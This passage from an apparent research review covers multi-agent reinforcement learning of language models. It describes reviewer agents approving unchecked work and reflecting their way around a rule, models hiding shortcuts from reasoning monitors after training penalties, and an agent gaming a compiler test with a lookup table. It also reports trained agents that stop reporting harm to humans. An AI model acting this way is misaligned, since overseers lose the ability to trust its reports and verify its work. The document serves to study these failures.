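For hidden version $h$, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$V(h) = R_{\text{check}}(h) - \max_a R_{\text{no check},\,a}(h), \qquad C = \max\bigl\{0,\ \min_h V(h)\bigr\}$$

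where $a$ ranges over the agent's possible answers to its own question. This is a difference reward for a single decision, with a worst case added.

With CREDIT, Muse and Opus checked, warned and succeeded in every test episode of all three versions. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B checked 99% of the time in the original version but succeeded in only 42.2% of episodes, mostly because agents failed to pass on or use what they had learned.

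The worst-case rule is strict because it bases credit on the smallest difference an agent's checking makes to the score. Two agents that do everything right score 0.55. If one stops checking, the score is 0.20 when its partner then chooses wrongly but 0.775 when the partner chooses correctly by chance. The smallest difference is therefore −0.225, and the credit is zero. All three of Opus's runs ended the final stage with zero credit and passed on other criteria, such as correct use of warnings. In the reversed version, Opus kept checking every time although no check improved the score. With CREDIT, it learned to check reliably but not to judge when checking is worthwhile. A developer who expects conditions to change may still want that habit.

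### Approving work without seeing it

When agents review each other's work, the outcome reward can favour skipping the check even without a pattern in the cases, which Muse's shortcut needed. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PROVE*, using a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two copies of a model work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solve a task with tools, exchange five rounds of messages, and accept or reject each other's work. They then learn whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private reflection that it keeps for later episodes.

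Under the rule, an agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log of tool calls. In the main setting, the partner cannot send a complete log, because the messages can carry about 1,000 characters in total and a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000. An agent that follows the rule must therefore always reject.

The agents' solutions are correct about 87% of the time, and each verdict that matches the truth earns a reward of 10. If the partner's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it without the log earns $10p$ on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting earns more whenever $p$ is above one half. At 87%, the averages are 8.7 and 1.3. An agent that obeys the rule and rejects the work therefore learns after most episodes that its verdict was wrong. After one such episode, an untrained agent concluded in its reflection that it should interpret the rule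 more loosely, and in the next episode it accepted.

The obvious remedy is a penalty for accepting faulty work. Let accepting earn +1 if the work is correct and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it is faulty, and let rejecting earn −1 and +1. The average rewards are

$$\text{accept: } p - (1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p) - p$$

Accepting pays more when

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.87$, the right-hand side is 1.48/0.13, so rejecting is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds about 11.4. This threshold rises to 36 at $p = 0.95$ and 196 at $p = 0.99$, so a penalty that works for today's agents becomes too small as they improve.

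The formula also implies that if the harm from accepting faulty work is below the threshold, and nobody relies on the review for another reason, unchecked approval is the better policy and the rule is too strict. Enforcing the rule therefore has to be justified by the harm of rare failures or by the value of the review itself.

### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE makes the reward depend on whether the log arrived:

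| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for every value of $p$, and there is no penalty to tune. But rejecting everything isn't the best policy, because an agent that obtains the log and judges correctly earns +1.

Each interaction contains hundreds of model calls and only a few verdicts, so Luo and colleagues gave every call its own credit. A verdict gets the reward in the table. A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, since it affects what each can verify. A reflection gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. A call made while solving a task gets +1 if the agent's solution is right and −1 if it isn't. GRPO then compares each call with the corresponding call in three other rollouts. If three agents reject without the log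 and one accepts, the acceptance gets a negative advantage, even if the accepting agent did well in the rest of its rollout.

Luo and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. On ten new sequences of tasks, with ten episodes each, the results in the main setting were:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
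| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Luo and colleagues call the behaviour in the first row collusion, although it requires no agreement or intent to deceive. Choosing a stronger model didn't prevent it. Among the ten models in the original study, the rate ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, which performed best on the tasks, had a rate of 82%.

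After four updates, a version trained without credit for task-solving calls solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method, and its rate of joint unchecked approval was 25.0%, compared with 8.3%. Training only the reviewing also changed the task-solving, which used the same weights.

The behaviour carried over to some new conditions. Joint unchecked approval was 0% with a reworded rule or half the message length, and 1.7% with double the length, compared with 40 to 52% for untrained agents. A trained agent with an untrained partner accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, so it didn't need a trained partner to resist. These results come from one training run on one family of games, with agents working only in pairs. The method also needs a rule whose evidence a program can check.

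Following the rule made the agents' verdicts less accurate, which the task success rate does not show. According to the published rates, the share of correct verdicts in the main setting fell from 64.5% to 17.5%, because the trained agents rejected nearly all the work and most of it was good. The rule requires them to reject work when no log can arrive. In practice, a developer would need somewhere to send the rejected work.

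### What the evidence check misses

Once a behavioural measure becomes a reward, training pushes agents towards whatever the measure counts, including behaviour it counts by mistake. To check whether a log has arrived, Luo and colleagues' program cuts it into 50-character pieces and tests whether at least 99% of them appear exactly in the messages. Agents can't pass this check just by claiming to have sent the log, and a forged log would fail it.

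But the check is sometimes too strict. In a second setting, where a message could hold the whole log, the trained agents accepted without a complete log in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. In 36.4% of these acceptances, the partner had sent the whole log with extra formatting characters, and in another 27.3% it had sent at least 90% of the log. The reviewer has no original to compare with, so the reward punished some agents for reasonable behaviour. When Luo and colleagues used a looser check that compares only letters and digits, acceptance without the log fell from 35.0% to 21.0%, so the improvement doesn't depend on which check is used.

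A larger gap is that an agent can receive a log without reading it. An agent that accepts every time the log arrives earns an average reward of 0.74 when 87% of the work is correct, so it has only a modest incentive to look for errors. In the setting with long messages, the published rates imply that untrained agents accepted 18 of 26 faulty solutions and trained agents accepted 15 of 28. Training made the agents much better at asking for the evidence but improved their use of it far less. Planting known errors in the logs would directly measure how well agents use them.

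### Penalising what a model writes about itself

A log records what an agent did. A model's written reasoning is also a useful record, but the model produces it, so training can change the record without changing the conduct. Google reported an accidental case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

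If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Both runs were small and separate from Google's production models, and they involved a single agent rather than a team.

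OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had reported a similar result from a deliberate experiment in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that read only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, and a monitor that also read its reasoning caught 95%. When OpenAI penalised the reasoning in training, the model still cheated, though less often, and stopped writing about it.

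A model's reasoning can also mislead when training doesn't directly penalize what the reasoning says. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet received hints about the answers to some questions. When it changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a KL penalty, which only discourages drift from the original model, produced models that cheated while their reasoning described honest work.

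PROVE also puts some pressure on private writing, since it rewards reflections for the verdicts that follow. Luo and colleagues' data allow a partial check for the same side effect. After a rejection that turned out wrong, the share of reflections that loosened the rule fell from 78% before training to 32% after it. If agents had only learned to hide their intentions, unchecked acceptances without such a reflection should have become more common. They remained rare, at 9% of the cases without a loosening reflection before training and 2% after it. But Luo and colleagues identified these reflections by keywords, so they could have missed the same idea expressed in new words.

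### When the judge is a language model

Many kinds of behaviour can't be checked exactly, so researchers ask language models to judge them. A judge's random errors only make the training updates noisier, but agents can learn to exploit consistent errors, such as a preference for confident explanations.

Agreement between judges mostly rules out random error, but judges can also agree because they share a bias. Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems*, had GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the logged decisions of a stock-forecasting system on six qualities, such as how well it recovered from errors. The system is a chain of conventional networks, not a team of language models. The judges' agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement depended on the questions, and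 was only 0.62 in a trial version with eight qualities.

Their other test is more informative about accuracy. They spoiled one quality in the logs while leaving the other five intact, and the judges lowered the score for that quality. The scores also correlated at 0.72 with the system's later risk-adjusted investment returns. However, the logs include recent forecasting errors, so the judges could partly have been scoring results instead of decisions.

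Al Ridhawi and colleagues then turned low scores into a penalty and trained the system's controller further. Its average forecasting error on later data fell from 0.61% to 0.54%. This is a good test of a judge-based reward because the judges had no part in measuring the error. However, the controller wrote no text and could adjust only two numbers each day, so it had little scope to game the judges' scores. A language agent that writes its own explanations has far more scope to do so.

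When a behaviour is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong about most of the rollouts it flags. Suppose 2% of rollouts contain a skipped check, and a judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it flags 18 correctly and 49 wrongly, so nearly three quarters of the penalties go to agents that didn't skip a check.

### Measures to keep out of training

These cases support rewarding a program's record that a log arrived or that tests ran, because an agent can improve that record only by producing the evidence. An agent's account of its own conduct is a poor thing to reward, because rewriting the account is usually easier than changing the conduct. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker favours rewarding only a model's actions during reinforcement learning, because otherwise training may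 teach the model to trick whatever grades its reasoning. The speaker concedes that an earlier stage of the same training, which used examples of good reasoning, did put some pressure on the model's reasoning.

The drawback of this policy is that developers may find misconduct in the reasoning and leave it unpunished. They can still respond by fixing the task or the outcome reward so that the shortcut is no longer rewarded. If they penalised the reasoning instead, they could lose the means of finding the next shortcut. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

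A behavioural measure can also stop being an independent check even when it isn't part of the reward. If developers train ten versions of a team and keep the one with the best behavioural score, they favour versions that happen to benefit from the measure's errors. Luo and colleagues limited this risk by setting the number of updates in advance and reporting the final version, whatever its results.

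## How behaviour outside the rewarded tasks changes during training

Training changes a model's weights, so it can affect behaviour in situations that the reward never covered. A team trained to build software might become less willing to share money in a game, or less likely to tell a human about a danger. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning looked for such changes. They trained a model to run small organisations and tested it at ten points during training on games and safety scenarios outside its training tasks. Most of Avalon-M1's 147 training environments involve software, science or finance. Despite its name, it isn't a system for playing the hidden-role game Avalon.

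### An organisation with a deadline

A lead agent, called the CEO, receives a task and a budget of up to eight hires. It writes a plan, decides which roles it needs and hires specialists to fill them. The agents share files, an archive and a message board, and each can read any teammate's full record, including its reasoning. All the agents use the same 120-billion-parameter model.

Zarov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2, and then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward for joint rollout $i$ is the sum of everything its agents earn:

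$$R_i = \sum_{k}\sum_{t} r_k^{(i)}(t)$$

Here $r_k^{(i)}(t)$ is the reward that agent $k$ triggers at token $t$ of its record, and the sums cover every agent and every token. In most environments, the procedure compares 16 rollouts of the same task, as GRPO does, and gives the same advantage to every token that any agent wrote in a rollout. This is undivided credit on a much larger scale than in MAGRPO.

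A penalty discourages the CEO from working alone. If the budget allows $b$ hires and the CEO makes $h$, the organisation's reward falls by $w(b-h)$, where the weight $w$ depends on the environment. For example, if the CEO makes five hires with a budget of eight, the penalty is $3w$. In a fifth of rollouts the budget is zero, so the model also trains as a single agent. Jha and colleagues point out that their reward, unlike this one, favours additional agents only if those agents contribute.

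The time limit gives organisations a reason to work in parallel. Suppose a program has ten parts, each worth one point and half an hour's work. With a two-hour limit, a single agent finishes four parts, while four agents that spend the first half hour planning can finish all ten. With a five-hour limit, the single agent would also finish, and both arrangements would earn the same reward. The limit therefore matters only when it cuts work short, which happened in 35 to 50% of rollouts in a typical step. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training.

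For tasks about growing wealth, such as betting and trading, Zarov and colleagues used a different advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}} - 1\right]$$

$R_i$ is now the logarithm of the factor by which the money grew, $K$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $\beta$ is about 0.26. A rollout that loses everything gets about −3.87, the lowest possible value. The formula makes agents cautious. Compared with no bet, a bet that doubles or halves the money with equal probability raises average wealth by 25%, but it raises the average of $e^{\beta R}$ by only 1.6%.

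### What the extra agents add

The average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% after fine-tuning to 51.8% at step 200. This average covers budgets of zero, two, four and eight hires, so it includes the model's improvement as a single agent.

To find out what the organisation itself adds, Zarov and colleagues gave the trained model a budget of eight hires and compared it with three alternatives. These were a single agent working normally, a single agent that had to generate as many tokens as the organisation before it could submit an answer, and eight agents working independently, with the same model choosing among their answers.

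| Benchmark | Single agent | Eight hires | Single agent, equal tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web research) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
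| Terminal-Bench (software) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

The organisation beat the normal single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. It helped most with work that agents could divide. It did worse on two of the three coding benchmarks, although the gap on SWE-Bench Pro was only two tasks out of 51. In a simulated betting season, which was scored separately, the organisation lost 23% of its money, while the single agent lost 4%.

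Most of the gain came from using more tokens. Zarov and colleagues ran the equal-token agent on 11 of the benchmarks where the organisation beat the normal single agent, and there the extra tokens alone produced about four fifths of the gain. Choosing only those benchmarks favours the organisation. Over all 14 benchmarks with an equal-token run, it was just 0.4 points ahead in the published scores. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a third as long as the equal-token agent when Zarov and colleagues calculated running times from fixed token speeds and measured tool times.

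### How the organisations learned to work

Zarov and colleagues used job titles to measure the growth of hierarchy. In 15 environments where agents build software, the share of hires with a lead title, such as Lead Engineer, rose from about 1% to 11%. The titles reflected a real difference in position. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another specialist's. The lead was also the main builder, making twice as many tool calls that produced work as the other specialists.

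A language model labelled a message as peer review if it evaluated a teammate's work and gave a verdict. The share of organisations with at least one such message rose from 40% to 67%. But the average rollout also grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. If reviews had kept occurring at random at the original rate, the longer rollouts alone would have raised the share to about 63%. The number of tokens used for writing and reading reviews rose from 900 to 2,900 per hour, which is better evidence of a change.

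Offers of help increased more than longer rollouts can explain. Zarov and colleagues counted teams in which a specialist, in its reasoning, planned or offered to help a teammate. The share of such teams rose from 10% to nearly 60%, while the same calculation predicts a rise to only about 18% from longer rollouts. They don't say whether they identified these passages with a language model or a keyword search.

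A language model classified how 7,906 organisations planned to build software. The share of plans that gave each agent a separate component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers, rose from 22% to 49%. People who checked a sample agreed with 95% of the labels.

The training didn't directly reward leads, reviews or offers of help, but each can help an organisation finish its task. The penalty for hiring too few agents may also have encouraged reviews, since a CEO with places to fill may hire a reviewer even if the task doesn't need one. Removing the reviewers from trained organisations would show how much they add.

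### Games outside the training tasks

Cooperation in the games showed no steady trend during training. In a public goods game, agents gave 49% of their money to the shared pool at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. The fall after step 100 is large, but the first and last results are about the same. When agents could punish one another, they gave 94 to 97% throughout.

The decline was steadier in the stag hunt. Eight agents each choose between a hare, which guarantees four tokens, and a stag, which is worth more but can be caught only if at least six of them choose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the groups coordinated in an average of 1.47 rounds out of three, down from 2.97.

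If each agent had independently picked the stag with 56% probability, hunts would have succeeded in about 24% of rounds. The groups coordinated in 49%, so some probably kept hunting together while others gave up. The share of agents whose reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%, but explicitly self-interested language did not increase.

Other games changed in different directions:

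- In a game between two teams, agents spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team at step 50 and 10 to 12% near the end. They kept most of the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. The pool that benefited everyone never received more than 1%.
- In a shared fishery, agents asked for close to the sustainable catch at every point in training.
- In a crew with too little air, two of the eight members had to leave for the others to survive. Enough members left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, two of 30 crews drew lots, but most of those chosen refused to go, and the air ran out.

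### Refusing harm and reporting it

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether agents would take part in something harmful and whether they would report it to humans. In one scenario, agents could take control from a human committee. In another, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report. In a third, agents faced an evaluation task they couldn't solve honestly, and confederates (agents playing a scripted role) urged them to attack a simulated model-hosting service. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times at each of the ten points.

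| Scenario | Agents that took part in the harm | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | None | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Doctored report | At most 1% | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, at most 3% from step 150 |

The first and last rows count runs in which at least one agent reported, while the middle row counts individual engineers, so their levels aren't directly comparable. The difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant for the doctored report.

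In most cases, the agents still recognised the problem. Between 88 and 98% of agents considered taking control from the committee, but none did. Until step 180, the agents considered alerting the evaluations team in their reasoning in at least 97% of cyberattack runs, even when nobody sent a report. That share fell to 70% at step 200.

During training, the agents kept refusing to cause harm as often as before but reported far fewer problems. Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. A developer who tested only for refusals would have missed the change.

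### What could have caused the changes

The version of Avalon-M1 from step 150 controlled the confederates in every test up to step 180, but in the last three tests the version under test controlled them. Reporting had already dropped to 3% or less by step 150, so this change can't explain the fall. It could have affected the later results, including the 70% at step 200.

A more serious limitation is that Zarov and colleagues report no results for these scenarios before step 50, so the fine-tuned model may have reported more or less often than the step-50 model. They also trained the model only once. Their statistical tests show that versions of this model differ, but a second run might not produce the same changes. The 81% in the public goods game could be a temporary peak in this run.

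Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation. This is plausible, since a report takes time and earns no reward. But reporting of the doctored document rose from 38% or less to 68% in the 20 steps after step 170, even though it was still unrewarded. The explanation also isn't specific to teams, since most training of single agents doesn't reward outside reports either.

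The group itself may be a cause, if each of the eight agents leaves the report to another agent. Running the same scenarios with one agent would test this.

The decline in cooperation in the stag hunt may come from how training treats risk rather than from the shared reward. The special advantage used for betting and trading rewards caution, and finance accounts for 21 of the 147 training environments. An agent that has learned to avoid large losses at betting may also prefer the guaranteed hare. Training the model again without the special advantage would test this explanation.

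Agents also learned to exploit faults in the training environments. In a task to write a C compiler, one agent built a table of outputs from an existing compiler and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest solution. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Rewarded cheating could affect behaviour elsewhere, but they did not test this. Later versions also differ from earlier ones in more than the amount of training, because of the fixes, the longer time limit and the new environments.

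There is no single-agent control to separate these causes from the team reward. Zarov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to train one on the same environments. The model's results with a budget of zero can't serve as that control because they come from the same weights.

### Other trained teams in unfamiliar conditions

Jha and colleagues included trained controls. In one task, each agent has a private number and at least one agent must submit the complete sorted list. Teams of four succeeded 93% of the time after training on a shared reward, but only 13% after training that rewarded each agent for its own list. The individually rewarded agents learned to wait for others' numbers, and many never sent their own. The shared reward therefore made agents share more information with teammates. In a maze-like search, where any agent could find the exit by itself, the two rewards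 worked about equally well.

The teams with a shared reward kept their advantage in the number task with up to twelve agents, despite training in teams of four. All methods performed poorly with sixteen. This shows that the habit of sharing transfers to larger teams, but not to new tasks or to reporting outside the team. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once.

Transfer to new tasks is the subject of Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. They trained agents to choose the best of four options when each agent has only part of a table of ratings. A program calculates how likely the right option $y^*$ is, given the information $K_i$ that agent $i$ has, and adds up the team's surprisal:

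$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

A true message that lowers $\Phi$ earns a reward. If it raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth two bits. Agents also earn rewards for asking useful questions and for using what they have learned.

Training with information rewards raised the average score of three small models by 3.5 to 4.5 points on seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks, while rewarding only the team's final result raised it by 0.2 to 1.6 points. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B also disclosed 74.3% of its private facts, up from 68.5%. But a separate analysis found withheld information in 18.7% of the models' conversations, compared with 18.5% before training. All seven tasks measure how well agents work together, which is much closer to the training than an oversight scenario is.

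Rewarding only wins also worked poorly in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a single player against fixed models. When only winning earned a reward, the player's average reward in the game Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. Rewarding correct guesses about the players' hidden teams worked better, raising a 7B model's accuracy in the game Avalon from about 55% to 78%. These results show that the choice of reward affects which skills improve, but they come from the tasks used in training, so they don't show whether the skills transfer to other tasks.

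Cooperative habits can carry over to a different game when a model learns them from examples. *You Only Align Once* (2026) used fine-tuning without reinforcement learning to make a Qwen3-14B model cooperate, then placed copies of it in a public goods game with unmodified agents. As the number of cooperative copies rose from zero to four, the unmodified agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 to 73.4. The cooperators that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards were much less successful with unfamiliar partners because greedy agents exploited them.

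### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out whether a shared reward makes agents less likely to report problems, researchers could train four versions of the same starting model on the same tasks with the same total computation:

- single agents, each rewarded for its own result;
- teams in which each agent is rewarded for its own result;
- teams with a shared reward;
- teams with a shared reward but no deadline and no penalty for hiring too few agents.

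Researchers would need several training runs of each version, because differences between runs could otherwise look like effects of the reward. They should test every run before reinforcement learning begins and at regular intervals afterwards, using the same confederate model each time. Each scenario should also have a one-agent and an eight-agent version.

If reporting fell equally in single agents and teams, the shared reward would not be the cause. If it fell only in teams with a shared reward, and did so in most runs, that would be strong evidence that the shared reward caused the fall. A fall only in the eight-agent scenarios would suggest that agents leave reporting to each other. If removing the deadline and the hiring penalty prevented the fall, the shared reward alone could not be the cause.

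Training four versions of a 120-billion-parameter model several times each would be expensive. Jha and colleagues used models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which are small enough to train many times but may not understand a scenario about a doctored safety report well enough for the test to be informative. Researchers would first have to find the smallest model that already recognises the problem reliably before training.
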